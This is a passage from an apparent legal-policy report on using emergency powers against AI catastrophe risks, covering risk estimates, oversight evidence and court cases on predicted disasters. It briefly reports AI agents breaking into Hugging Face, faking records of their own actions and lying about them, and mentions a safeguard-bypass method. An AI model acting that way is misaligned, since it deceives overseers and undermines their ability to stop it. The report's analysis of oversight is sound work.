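The final figure is about one in 560, or 0.18 per cent. If the minister had thought before the test that there was only a 30 per cent chance that the model had the capability, the estimated chance of catastrophe would have been 0.06 per cent. The finding would therefore have tripled the estimate, but even proof of the capability could not have raised it above 0.2 per cent.

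The other four numbers are also much harder to estimate. If each could be half or double the figure in the table, the final chance could be anywhere from about one in 8,900 to one in 35, a 256-fold range. All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by coincidence, but they could be if the same group of experts was too relaxed or too alarmed about everything.

Multiplying like this can also understate the danger if the last two steps are estimated as if for an ordinary attack. A model that can break into a power grid may also be able to switch off the alarms and interfere with the repairs. If that meant safeguards failed 60 per cent of the time and the response failed 40 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 2.2 per cent, or 12 times the figure in the table.

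The risk also grows with the number of models. If twenty similar models each carry an independent 0.18 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is about 3.5 per cent. But that is the risk from the industry as a whole, not from a single event or situation.

A capability finding mainly affects the first row of the table. The Hugging Face incident is more informative because, on a small scale, the first four steps all happened. Its bearing on the fifth is less clear. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, which suggests that its response worked. But Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had also slowed because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents were learning little that helped them cheat. Hugging Face might have had more trouble stopping agents that had a reason to continue.

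The access row may be the easiest for a government to check. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where a company uses an AI system and what tools and permissions it gives the system. An inspector could find out whether a model is connected to a power company's network without understanding how the model works internally.

### Who holds the evidence and who can check it

AI companies hold most of the evidence, including the models, the test results and the records of what their agents have done. Governments see much of it only because companies let them. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, and developers let it turn off their filters for testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works under voluntary agreements. According to Perez, its predecessor signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and by May 2026 the agreements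 also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI. AISI lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found it behind the leading closed American models at hacking.

This arrangement would be harder to sustain if test results could trigger emergency powers. A company that expected a bad result to lead to confiscation might delay the test or stop inviting the government in. Even a willing company may not know what has happened on its own computers, as OpenAI did not for much of July.

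Government testers can make mistakes too. AISI acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider giving agents open internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It planned an independent review by METR.

A further problem, which flood forecasts don't have, is that an AI agent can falsify the evidence about itself. Some of the agents at OpenAI faked records of their own actions, and one of the October agents lied about what it had done. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, regards this as a basic difference between AI and older machines. A train may be hard to stop because it is heavy, but an AI agent may work against the people trying to stop it and corrupt the evidence they need for the decision.

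### What evidence should justify a stop

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is only one part of what is needed to stop an AI system. The law must also settle who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough ("epistemic triggers"), and whose knowledge counts ("epistemic standing"). With an escalator, the last two are simple, because anyone can see that a passenger is trapped and anyone may press the button. With a frontier model, the only sign of danger may be a pattern in test data that few people can interpret, and most of those people work for the company that made the model.

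Perez's main example is a dispute from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

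The first reply, if true, was good, because it meant that the safeguards mostly worked. The second suggested that stopping these two models would achieve little. The third was weaker, since a government that had to wait for proof of harm could never prevent any. All three reflected a disagreement over whether the company or the government should have the final say on how dangerous the models were. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

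Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and was fully restored on 1 July. This suggests that ministers who make emergency regulations could usefully state at the outset which weakness worries them, so that everyone knows what evidence should end the regulations.

Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents to see how often anyone stopped a harmful AI system, and found that nobody did in about 80 per cent of them. The figure is approximate because two AI models sorted the incidents, and it covers harms that had already happened. Perez concludes that existing institutions can act once harm is visible, but are much weaker against catastrophes that develop too quickly for a court or agency to assemble the evidence. One proposed remedy is to give public authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see that evidence. This would address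 the main weakness of the voluntary agreements, which is that a company can avoid scrutiny by withdrawing its cooperation.

The amount of evidence needed should also depend on what the government wants to do. The Hugging Face incident would probably have justified ordering OpenAI to suspend one research model for a few weeks if the company had not done so itself. Emergency regulations can go much further, so they should require more evidence. The British Act largely leaves the minister to decide how much evidence is enough, and it does not require the minister to get advice from AISI or any other technical body before making regulations.

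## How courts and governments have treated predicted technological disasters

Courts and governments have dealt with predicted disasters from several technologies besides AI. They mostly used ordinary regulation, lawsuits or contingency planning, so these cases are only analogies for applying a general emergency statute.

### Lead in petrol

In the mid-1970s, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, which refiners added to raise its octane rating. Lead is poisonous in high doses, and car exhausts produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children from flaking paint, so nobody could say how much harm leaded petrol did. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency found that leaded petrol posed "a significant risk of harm", particularly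 to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove that leaded petrol caused actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It said that a hurricane may endanger a town that then escapes unscathed. One company replied that people know from experience what hurricanes do, whereas nobody had seen a disaster caused by leaded petrol. The judges answered that this is true of any new kind of threat and does not mean that there is no danger. A minister defending a warning about AI could use the same answer.

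The judges also held that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A small chance of a great harm can therefore be as dangerous as a large chance of a smaller one.

Three of the dissenters were willing to assume that the agency had read the law correctly, but thought its evidence was poor. They quoted an internal EPA memo about the theory that children were swallowing street dust containing lead from exhausts, which said that none of the studies cited had "directly implicated" exhaust lead in harm to any human being. Later evidence supported the agency. The amount of lead in Americans' blood fell sharply as refiners removed lead from petrol.

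"Endanger" is close in meaning to "threatens" in the British Act, and Canada's definition covers a situation that "seriously endangers" Canadians. A lawyer could therefore cite *Ethyl* to argue that a small chance of an AI catastrophe threatens serious damage. The case is less useful for arguing that a catastrophe is "about to occur", because the EPA used an ordinary regulatory power to make a gradual change, after almost three years of consultation. The judges also noted that Congress had left out the phrase "imminent and substantial endangerment", which it used in other laws.

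The *Ethyl* judges cited a 1972 decision about a power closer to an emergency power, which let the EPA suspend a pesticide's registration before the usual proceedings had finished if the pesticide was an "imminent hazard". The court in that case required only a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two those proceedings would take. The invented expert forecast of a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over five years would fail this test, because the chance over one or two years would be only 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

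### Expected harm and very large disasters

The trade-off in *Ethyl* resembles a formula that economists and risk analysts often use:

expected harm = probability × magnitude

A 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths. If only expected harm mattered, a government would treat these two dangers alike.

The formula gives strange results when the harm is human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction comes to 80 expected deaths. If a government could use emergency powers whenever expected deaths reached 50, a one in 160 million chance of extinction would be enough. If it also counted 10,000 trillion people who might live in the future, a one in 200 trillion chance would be enough. Nobody could prove that a new technology was safer than that, so the government could use its powers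 against almost any new technology.

The same reasoning can support the opposite decision. The company that built the model might reply that the model has a one in 100 million chance of finding the cure for a future plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Nobody can measure either probability, so the minister could not tell which was larger.

One solution is to set a floor, or minimum probability, that a danger must reach however large the harm would be. The table below uses invented figures for the coming year and assumes the government requires a danger to have at least 50 expected deaths and a probability of at least one in 1,000.

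| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Qualifies without a floor? | Qualifies with a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 60% | 200 | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe factory | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | No | No |
| Stolen AI model | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Experiment said to risk extinction | 1 in 100 million | 8 billion | 80 | Yes | No |

A probability floor can also exclude serious risks, such as a one in 2,000 chance of extinction, which comes to 4 million expected deaths and would be reckless to ignore. Parliament could still pass an ordinary law to address a risk below the floor for emergency powers, and legislators could set a lower floor for worse harms, provided it never fell to zero. They would also have to specify the period over which the probability is measured. The forecast of 2 per cent over five years is well above a floor of one in 1,000, but it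 comes to about one in 3,000 over 30 days, so a minister who could choose the period could often decide whether the risk met the floor.

In a footnote, the *Ethyl* judges said that their principle "must be confined to reasonable limits", and gave the example of the worst class of nuclear reactor accident. In an earlier case, the court had found such an accident so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention when reviewing a new reactor's environmental effects. The *Ethyl* judges did not say how unlikely a harm must be to fall outside the principle. A minimum probability would be difficult to apply to AI because the probabilities are so uncertain. Courts have more often looked at the quality of the evidence.

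### Asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. In 1973 the federal government and its allies in a pollution lawsuit alleged that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos, and that people were breathing them in Silver Bay and drinking them in Duluth's tap water. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled a lot of it, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was dangerous. After a 139-day trial, Judge Miles Lord found that the discharges "substantially" endangered public health. On 20 April 1974 he ordered the company to stop them immediately, which closed the plant.

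Two days later the Eighth Circuit appeals court suspended the order. The judges explained in *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974) that two important quantities were unknown: how many fibres people were taking in, and how many they could take in safely. Arnold Brown, the main expert appointed by the trial court, thought the counts could be wrong by a factor of at least nine in either direction, so a count of 100 fibres might mean 11 or 900.

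Researchers had also examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and found almost no fibres. Before the results came in, Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' chief medical witness, had said that such a finding would lead him to think there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to prove much. The lack of any known illness was not very reassuring, because asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had been running for only 19.

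In its final decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the full Eighth Circuit accepted, on the strength of a reasonable but unproved medical theory, that the company's waste endangered health, and held that the company had to stop putting it in the lake. But the court said that Judge Lord had been wrong to close the plant immediately, because the risk was "potential, not imminent or certain". Closure would have put more than 3,000 people out of work, and Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* notes that the plant produced 12 per cent of the country's iron ore. The company had offered to spend $243 million on changes to the plant. The court told it to start reducing its air pollution at once, since the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger, and gave it a reasonable time to find a site on land for the waste. The company began dumping on land only in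 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*.

The same evidence therefore justified a gradual change but not an immediate shutdown. A minister who wants to use emergency regulations to close an AI company on the basis of a capability finding could face the same objection. Like the fibres, the model would be dangerous in one setting, a simulated network, and of uncertain danger elsewhere. However, waiting is often less harmful with pollution than with AI. Another month of dumping would have added a little to what people had already swallowed, whereas a model's weights could leak in an afternoon and the leak could not be reversed.

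On 5 April 1974, before Judge Lord's order, the Army's chief of engineers used an emergency power in response to the fibres, deciding that several cities on the lake needed emergency supplies of clean drinking water. The government later challenged an order about who should pay for the water, but continued to supply it. The chief's decision is easy to reconcile with the court's later view that the danger was not imminent, because supplying filtered water does little harm if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

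### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a machine near Geneva that accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel and smashes them together. Before it reached full power, some critics feared that it would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought this was impossible.

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop several American agencies and CERN, the European organisation that runs the Large Hadron Collider, from operating it (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, 2008). The judge held that American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

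Wagner lost his appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To have standing, the right to bring a case, he had to show a "credible threat of harm". The judges said he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear was not enough. Even if he had shown a credible threat, the case would have failed, because the United States was only an observer on CERN's council and could not have stopped the experiments.

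The *Sancho* decision was three pages long, set no precedent and did not examine the physics. Standing rules also exclude some well-supported forecasts. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026) records that in June 2026 the same court upheld the dismissal of a climate lawsuit by 22 young people, partly for lack of standing. But claimants do not always have to show when the harm will occur. When restaurants challenged limits on natural gas in Berkeley, California, the court accepted a credible threat of "probabilistic harm" without asking for an exact date, according to a case summary from Lewis & Clark Law School. A minister does not need standing to make emergency regulations, so *Sancho* is useful mainly as an example of a threat that judges did not find credible.

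In *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010), Germany's Constitutional Court explained in much more detail what a claimant must show. A German woman living in Zurich argued that her government had a duty to protect her life and should press CERN to limit the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger. She said that in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left.

The court accepted a version of the trade-off in *Ethyl*, under which the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability needed before the state must act. For a disaster of "apocalyptic" size, the court went further and required that scientists be able to rule it out for practical purposes. If they are seriously discussing a way it could happen, the state must take suitable precautions, and a state involved in the dangerous activity must stop taking part.

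The woman still lost, because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The court said that a warning had to address the arguments against it at a reasonable technical level, could not depend on assumptions that contradicted well-tested science, and had to describe a chain of causes that somebody could check independently. She relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out. She also could not meet the requirement by challenging the government to prove her wrong, because the court reasoned that anybody could then stop any research by inventing a suitable disaster. These requirements applied however large the predicted disaster was. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the court also relied on the "overwhelming scientific opinion" that the experiments were safe.

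That opinion rested on evidence as well as theory. In a review for CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no risk from several hypothetical dangers, including black holes. A later German ruling relied on CERN's safety studies, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. One of the main arguments was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly cause similar collisions. A brochure from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gives an estimate that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth over several billion years equal about a million collider experiments.

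By the usual statistical rule, a million trials without a disaster suggest that the chance per trial is below about three in a million. That alone would not settle the matter, since three in a million times 8 billion people is 24,000 expected deaths. Also, nobody would be around to count the trials if one had destroyed the Earth. Stars are better evidence, because astronomers would notice if they disappeared. The stars have survived even though KIT estimates that more than ten trillion natural experiments take place across the universe every second.

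Unlike the collider's defenders, AI developers cannot cite billions of years of similar events in nature as evidence of safety. The German court also distinguished the collider from nuclear power stations, where everyone agreed that radioactive material was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. A model that has already broken into real computers is more like the power station, while a warning about a future model with unspecified capabilities is closer to the collider. Even so, many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so a German claimant with a well-argued AI warning would have a better chance than the woman from Zurich. But that claim would concern the state's duty to protect people, and its success would not by itself give the government emergency powers.

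### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat the year 2000 as 1900. The predicted disaster had a known cause and an exact date, but nobody knew how many important systems would fail or whether the failures would spread.

*'Martial law' rushed for Y2K chaos* (Pugliese, 1998) describes a report by the year 2000 planning group of Canada's federal emergency agency. The group called for orders and regulations under the Emergencies Act to be ready by the end of March 1999, and said the government should consider using the Act if the bug caused widespread chaos. The planners apparently did not think that the approaching date was enough to justify using the Act. This fits the Act's wording, which requires the cabinet to believe that an emergency already exists. The armed forces were also preparing to help civil authorities, in Operation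 Abacus, according to a committee report from the House of Commons of Canada.

The American government mostly relied on money, persuasion and ordinary legislation. Congress provided $3.35 billion in what it called emergency funds, according to Route Fifty's *Koskinen* (1999). The emergency label released the money but gave nobody power over private companies. The president's council on the Year 2000 problem could not make industries assess their own systems, according to Route Fifty's *FEMA calls on president's council for more help on 2000 preparations* (1998). Congress instead passed a law protecting companies that shared information. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a briefing for Congress, listed further legislation that Congress might consider, including emergency preparedness measures.

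Lawyers who reviewed the federal government's powers read the Stafford Act's definition of a "major disaster" literally. They concluded that the president could declare one only if a computer failure had set off a fire, flood or explosion. A power cut caused by AI would likewise qualify only if it had set off one of these.

It is unclear whether British ministers considered using the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which by then covered events that were "about to occur". On 30 December 1999 they could have argued that computer failures were about to occur, but would also have needed evidence that the failures would probably deprive people of essentials.

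Few serious failures occurred when the year 2000 began. Some people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had worked. Both may be partly right, but it is hard to tell how far each is true because so many organisations had fixed their systems. A successful response to an AI warning could leave the same uncertainty.

### Supported and speculative dangers

The following table compares the four cases by the kinds of evidence behind each warning.

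| Danger | Mechanism | Earlier signs | Expert opinion | Estimate that somebody could test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | People absorb lead from exhausts | Lead poisoning from other sources | Divided | Levels of lead in blood | Gradual reduction |
| Fibres in Lake Superior | Swallowed fibres cause cancer, an unproved theory | Cancer in asbestos workers | Concern, but no agreed probability | Fibres in tissue, which were almost absent | Time to move the waste |
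| Collider | Black holes grow, which most physicists ruled out | None | Overwhelmingly that there was no danger | Survival of stars, which suggested safety | None |
| Year 2000 problem | Programs misread the date | Faults found in testing | Agreement on the fault, not its effects | Running systems with the clock set forward | Repairs and contingency plans |

Courts seem to require, at minimum, a coherent mechanism by which the disaster would happen. The German court was not given one, so it did not need to decide how likely the disaster was. The mechanism did not have to be proven, since the American judges accepted an untested theory about swallowed fibres. For AI, "the model could use stolen passwords to shut down a hospital network" describes a mechanism. "A sufficiently intelligent system could do anything" does not, because it leaves out how the harm would occur.

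The lead rules survived without agreement among experts. Public comments on them were about evenly split, although independent scientists who commented favoured them by about two to one. Disagreement from some prominent researchers is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an AI warning. The collider warning had a different problem, because even the scientists who took it seriously claimed only that nobody had disproved it.

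Earlier signs of danger strengthen a warning, but a rule that always required them would exclude every new kind of disaster. The Hugging Face break-in is useful evidence of what AI agents may do, but it does not show that a similar group of agents could cause mass deaths. Similarly, cancer among asbestos workers did not prove that Duluth's water was deadly.

A testable estimate lets a government find out that it is wrong. The Duluth tissue study shows how easily people can lose that benefit, since the plaintiffs questioned the test only after it had gone against them. A government worried about an AI model could avoid this by publishing, before its laboratory tests the model, which results would lead it to act and which would lead it to drop the matter.

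## What the decision-maker must believe and how courts review it

Most emergency statutes require a named official to hold a particular belief about the emergency before using the powers. A court reviewing the decision usually examines that belief and the reasons for it, rather than deciding for itself whether there was an emergency. The belief a statute requires therefore affects how well supported a warning of an AI catastrophe must be.

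### From a bare determination to reasonable grounds

The loosest standard requires only a president's determination. Under the US Stafford Act, it is enough that the president "determines" that states need federal help, and the National Emergencies Act does not mention belief. A president who declared an emergency over AI would not have to show what evidence they had relied on.

Under New Zealand's 2002 Act, the test was how things "appear" to the minister, and under Britain's Emergency Powers Act 1920, it was how they "appear" to the monarch. The word suits an official who has an hour to decide, because something can appear true after a quick look.

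The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires whoever makes emergency regulations to be "satisfied" that the conditions are met, and Australia's Act uses the same word for the prime minister. The word suggests that the person has considered the question and reached a conclusion. But British judges would probably review "appears" and "satisfied" in much the same way, since both describe a state of mind without specifying the grounds for it.

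Canada's Emergencies Act is the strictest of these statutes because the cabinet must believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists. The original bill required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that one existed. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, Parliament changed the wording in about 20 places in 1988, and the minister responsible, Perrin Beatty, said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

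Strict wording does not guarantee strict review by the courts. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), a wartime regulation let the British home secretary detain people he had "reasonable cause to believe" were hostile. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough for him to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, and later judges have agreed with him.

The belief standard governs how sure a minister must be that the statutory conditions are met. How likely the harm must be depends on words in the definition such as "threatens" or "may result in". A strict belief standard therefore does not require the disaster itself to be likely. In the earlier example of a break-in at an AI company, the minister could be certain that thieves were inside the network and still think a catastrophe improbable.

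### The duty to inquire

The main British case on the word "satisfied" was about schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to turn grammar schools into comprehensives that September. The education secretary could overrule a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably. He ordered the council to carry out the plan, partly because he doubted that it had time to choose pupils for 240 grammar school places.

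The House of Lords ruled against the Education Secretary in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977. The judges said that an unreasonable council was one that acted as no sensible council would, and that he had no adequate basis for thinking Tameside was doing so. Lord Diplock said that a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

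A minister could fail either part of this test in an AI case. Under the British Act, the minister must ask whether an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. Asking only whether advanced AI is dangerous would be asking the wrong question, even if the answer were well informed. A minister could also ask the right question but lack relevant information, for example by never checking whether the laboratory had tested the version of the model now in use.

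The duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the decision-maker should choose how much to investigate, and that judges should step in only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought the inquiries sufficient. What is reasonable also depends on the time available. A call to the AI Security Institute (AISI) might be enough if a model's weights were leaking that afternoon, but not if the minister had three weeks.

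### Assessing a future risk

In the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), the home secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion over alleged links to a group involved in terrorism on the Indian subcontinent. A specialist tribunal had required proof "to a high degree of probability" that the man was a danger to national security, according to the Law Gazette.

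The Lords rejected this approach. As LawTeacher's *Secretary of State for Home Department v Rehman* summarises the decision, the government had to prove specific past facts on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), but its overall judgment about the danger did not have to meet that standard. Lord Slynn said that the home secretary could take precautions without waiting for harm. Lord Hoffmann put less weight on proving each fact, because the case was about the extent of a future risk.

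*Rehman* concerned deportation, but the same reasoning would help a minister warned about an AI model. The minister should have evidence that a past event, such as the model copying itself to an outside server, probably happened. But the minister could reasonably act on the risk that the copy might attack hospitals without showing that an attack was more likely than not, or that the model had ever harmed anyone.

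Lord Hoffmann also explained that less likely claims need stronger evidence. The case note *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* quotes his example that it would take more cogent evidence to show that an animal seen in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. By the same reasoning, a report that AI agents had broken into another company without instructions would need less cogent evidence now than a few years ago, because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made such a report more plausible.

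### Whether there was an emergency after September 11

The British case closest to a review of an emergency declaration is the House of Lords' decision in *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). It concerned the same detention of terrorism suspects that the Strasbourg court considered in 2009. The government had to show both that a public emergency threatened the life of the nation and that the detention was strictly required.

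Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, or at least gave the government the benefit of the doubt. Lord Bingham had misgivings, but called the question a "pre-eminently political judgment" that required a prediction of what people around the world might do. He contrasted such predictions with those about the moon or the tide at London Bridge. He added that a prediction was not unreasonable just because the predicted event never happened.

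AI warnings fall between Lord Bingham's two kinds of prediction. Whether a model completed a simulated attack is a technical question with a definite answer, so judges can check whether the minister described the result correctly. Whether criminals will obtain and use the model is much more like the question about terrorists. A court would therefore probably defer more to a minister's view of the danger than to their reading of a test report.

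Most of the judges nevertheless ruled against the detention. They found it disproportionate and discriminatory because it applied only to foreigners, and the Strasbourg court later agreed. An AI regulation could fail in the same way if it shut down one company's model but not a rival's that was equally dangerous and exposed.

Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to find that there was no qualifying emergency. He did not deny that terrorists might kill many people, but he thought the nation's institutions and its existence as a civil community would survive such attacks. The real threat to the nation's life, he said, "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He had supported deference to the home secretary in *Rehman*, so his dissent was more about the meaning of the words than about the evidence.

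On that view, an AI attack that blacked out several cities would not be enough to suspend human rights, but a permanent loss of control over AI probably would. The British Act sets a lower threshold, since it covers serious damage to human welfare in a single English region. Lord Hoffmann's objection would matter mainly if ministers also wanted to suspend a Convention right.

Courts could give a stronger remedy under the Act than the Lords could in 2004. The Lords quashed the order suspending the right to liberty, but could only declare that the Act of Parliament authorising the detention was incompatible with human rights. The detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. Emergency regulations count as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, even when they amend an Act of Parliament, so judges could quash them.

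### The Canadian litigation

Canada has declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act only once, in February 2022, in response to protesters blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. To declare this public order emergency, the cabinet needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to the security of Canada, which in this case meant politically motivated "serious violence".

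The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the cabinet did not have those grounds. Justice Richard Mosley said the standard requires more than suspicion but less than proof on a balance of probabilities, and is based on probability rather than possibility, as quoted in a summary by ACLRC (2024), a civil liberties research centre in Alberta. Mosley admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight and a fuller record, and that he might have supported the declaration if he had been in cabinet at the time.

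The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on 16 January 2026. It agreed with the government that the final decision to declare an emergency deserved great deference, because it involved policy and fast-moving events. But the cabinet could make that decision only once it had met the Act's legal conditions, and the judges reviewed its reasoning on those conditions much more closely.

The court found the evidence insufficient. The government's published explanation emphasized lost trade, but the court held that economic disruption was not serious violence, and that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm. Other passages were speculative, such as a statement that the protests "could" increase support for violent extremism. The explanation also mentioned bomb threats to hospitals in Vancouver but conceded that nobody had linked them to the protests.

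The only clear evidence of threatened serious violence came from Coutts, Alberta, where police had seized guns and ammunition and made arrests. The judges did not think this was enough to justify the declaration. They also gave substantial weight to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's conclusion that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada as the law defined it.

The cabinet was free to disagree with the service. On the day of the declaration, the country's most senior civil servant asked for another threat assessment, and the prime minister was told in a memorandum that a more detailed one was coming separately, but that assessment never came. The memorandum also included a warning that its own conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

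*Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on Administrative Law Matters, reads this part of the judgment as coming close to a duty to seek more information, or at least as allowing a court to hold a failure to seek it against the government. That is much like *Tameside*, which the post does not mention. The legal scholar who wrote the post had helped the lawyers for one of the groups challenging the declaration.

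The government argued that it did not have to wait for violence to erupt. The court replied that this might be a good reason for using the power, but it could not replace reasonable grounds for believing that a threat existed. In an AI case, a wish to be cautious could likewise explain why ministers acted sooner rather than later, but it would not be evidence that a model had escaped.

In the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), the government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. It argued that the lower courts had substituted their own view of the evidence for the cabinet's, when they should have asked only whether the cabinet acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds. It also objected that the appeal judges had made the government prove its decision was reasonable, although Canadian law normally requires the challenger to prove it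 was unreasonable. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau had concluded in 2023 that the government met the threshold, and that conclusion is some evidence that reasonable people could disagree.

The complaint about the burden of proof looks fair. The complaint about hindsight is weaker against the appeal court than against Mosley, because the cabinet could have known on the day of the declaration that the second assessment had not arrived. A government facing an AI emergency would be in the same position if it acted while its own experts were still running the decisive test, unless it could show that waiting was too dangerous.

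On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and two cross-appeals. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows filing deadlines until May 2027 and no hearing date yet. Even if the appeal fails, courts might defer slightly more to a declaration of a public welfare emergency caused by AI, because the definition of that emergency does not include the intelligence service's narrow list of threats, on which the court of appeal relied heavily. The requirement of reasonable grounds would still be the same.

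### Why American courts rarely question the emergency

American judges have much less to review, because the National Emergencies Act gives them no test for the president's decision. It neither defines an emergency nor says what the president must believe to declare one. The Supreme Court has also held that the general statute for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president, and that courts usually cannot review a choice that Congress has left to the president's discretion.

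Congress kept the main check for itself, the power to end an emergency by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. When opponents challenged President Donald Trump's 2019 emergency at the Mexican border, judges who ruled against the government generally found the spending on a wall unlawful without invalidating the emergency itself.

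The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the economic emergency statute. On 20 February 2026 the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It did not decide whether the drugs or the deficits were an "unusual and extraordinary threat", or whether a court could review that finding.

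Chief Justice John Roberts cited the government's claim that the declaration was unreviewable as one reason to doubt that Congress had attached such a large power to it. He also quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The same three said that emergency statutes are not exempt from the rule that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates very great powers.

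A president who declared an AI emergency would therefore probably not have to defend the forecast in court. The parties would argue about whether the threat had a foreign source and whether IEEPA allowed the particular order. The Court said it was not setting the limits of the president's power to regulate imports, so the ruling leaves much unsettled about orders such as a ban on foreign access to a model.

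The result can differ when Congress gives an emergency power to someone other than the president. In the Campbell coal plant case, the D.C. Circuit examined whether the energy secretary had identified an emergency, because the statute set a condition and allowed people affected by the order to challenge it.

### The statement under section 20(5)

To see what the opening statement of British emergency regulations would involve, suppose AISI finds on Monday that a model can take over a simulation of the control software that several British electricity networks use. On Wednesday the developer reports that somebody has copied the model's weights to a British data centre, but it does not know who did it or which data centre has the copy. Ministers want regulations requiring data-centre owners to search for the copy and disconnect it.

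The table's left column lists the requirements of section 20(5), and the right column lists suggested material for the minister to have on file to support them.

| The statement must | Supporting record |
|---|---|
| Specify the nature of the emergency | The test report and the evidence of the theft |
| Declare that the maker is satisfied that the conditions in section 21 are met | Why the theft threatens serious damage, and why new rules are necessary and urgent |
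| Declare that the regulations contain only appropriate provisions | Engineers' advice that a search could find the copy |
| Declare that their effect is in due proportion to the emergency | The cost to data centres and their customers, and the damage a search could prevent |
| Declare that they are compatible with Convention rights | Legal advice on privacy and property |
| If a minister makes them, declare that arranging for the monarch to do so would cause serious delay | How long that would take, and how quickly the thieves could move the copy |

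Only the first item needs a description. For the others, whoever makes the regulations must declare that they are satisfied, but the Act doesn't require them to give evidence or reasons. A minister could comply in less than a page. The supporting record would matter if somebody challenged the regulations, because British judges expect the government to explain its decision candidly and are wary of reasons officials think of afterwards.

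The description of the emergency needs the most care. It would be safer to write that the stolen model took over simulated network controls in testing and may be able to disable real ones. Writing that "an unknown person holds a copy of a model that can disable Britain's electricity networks" would overstate the evidence, because the testers used a simulation.

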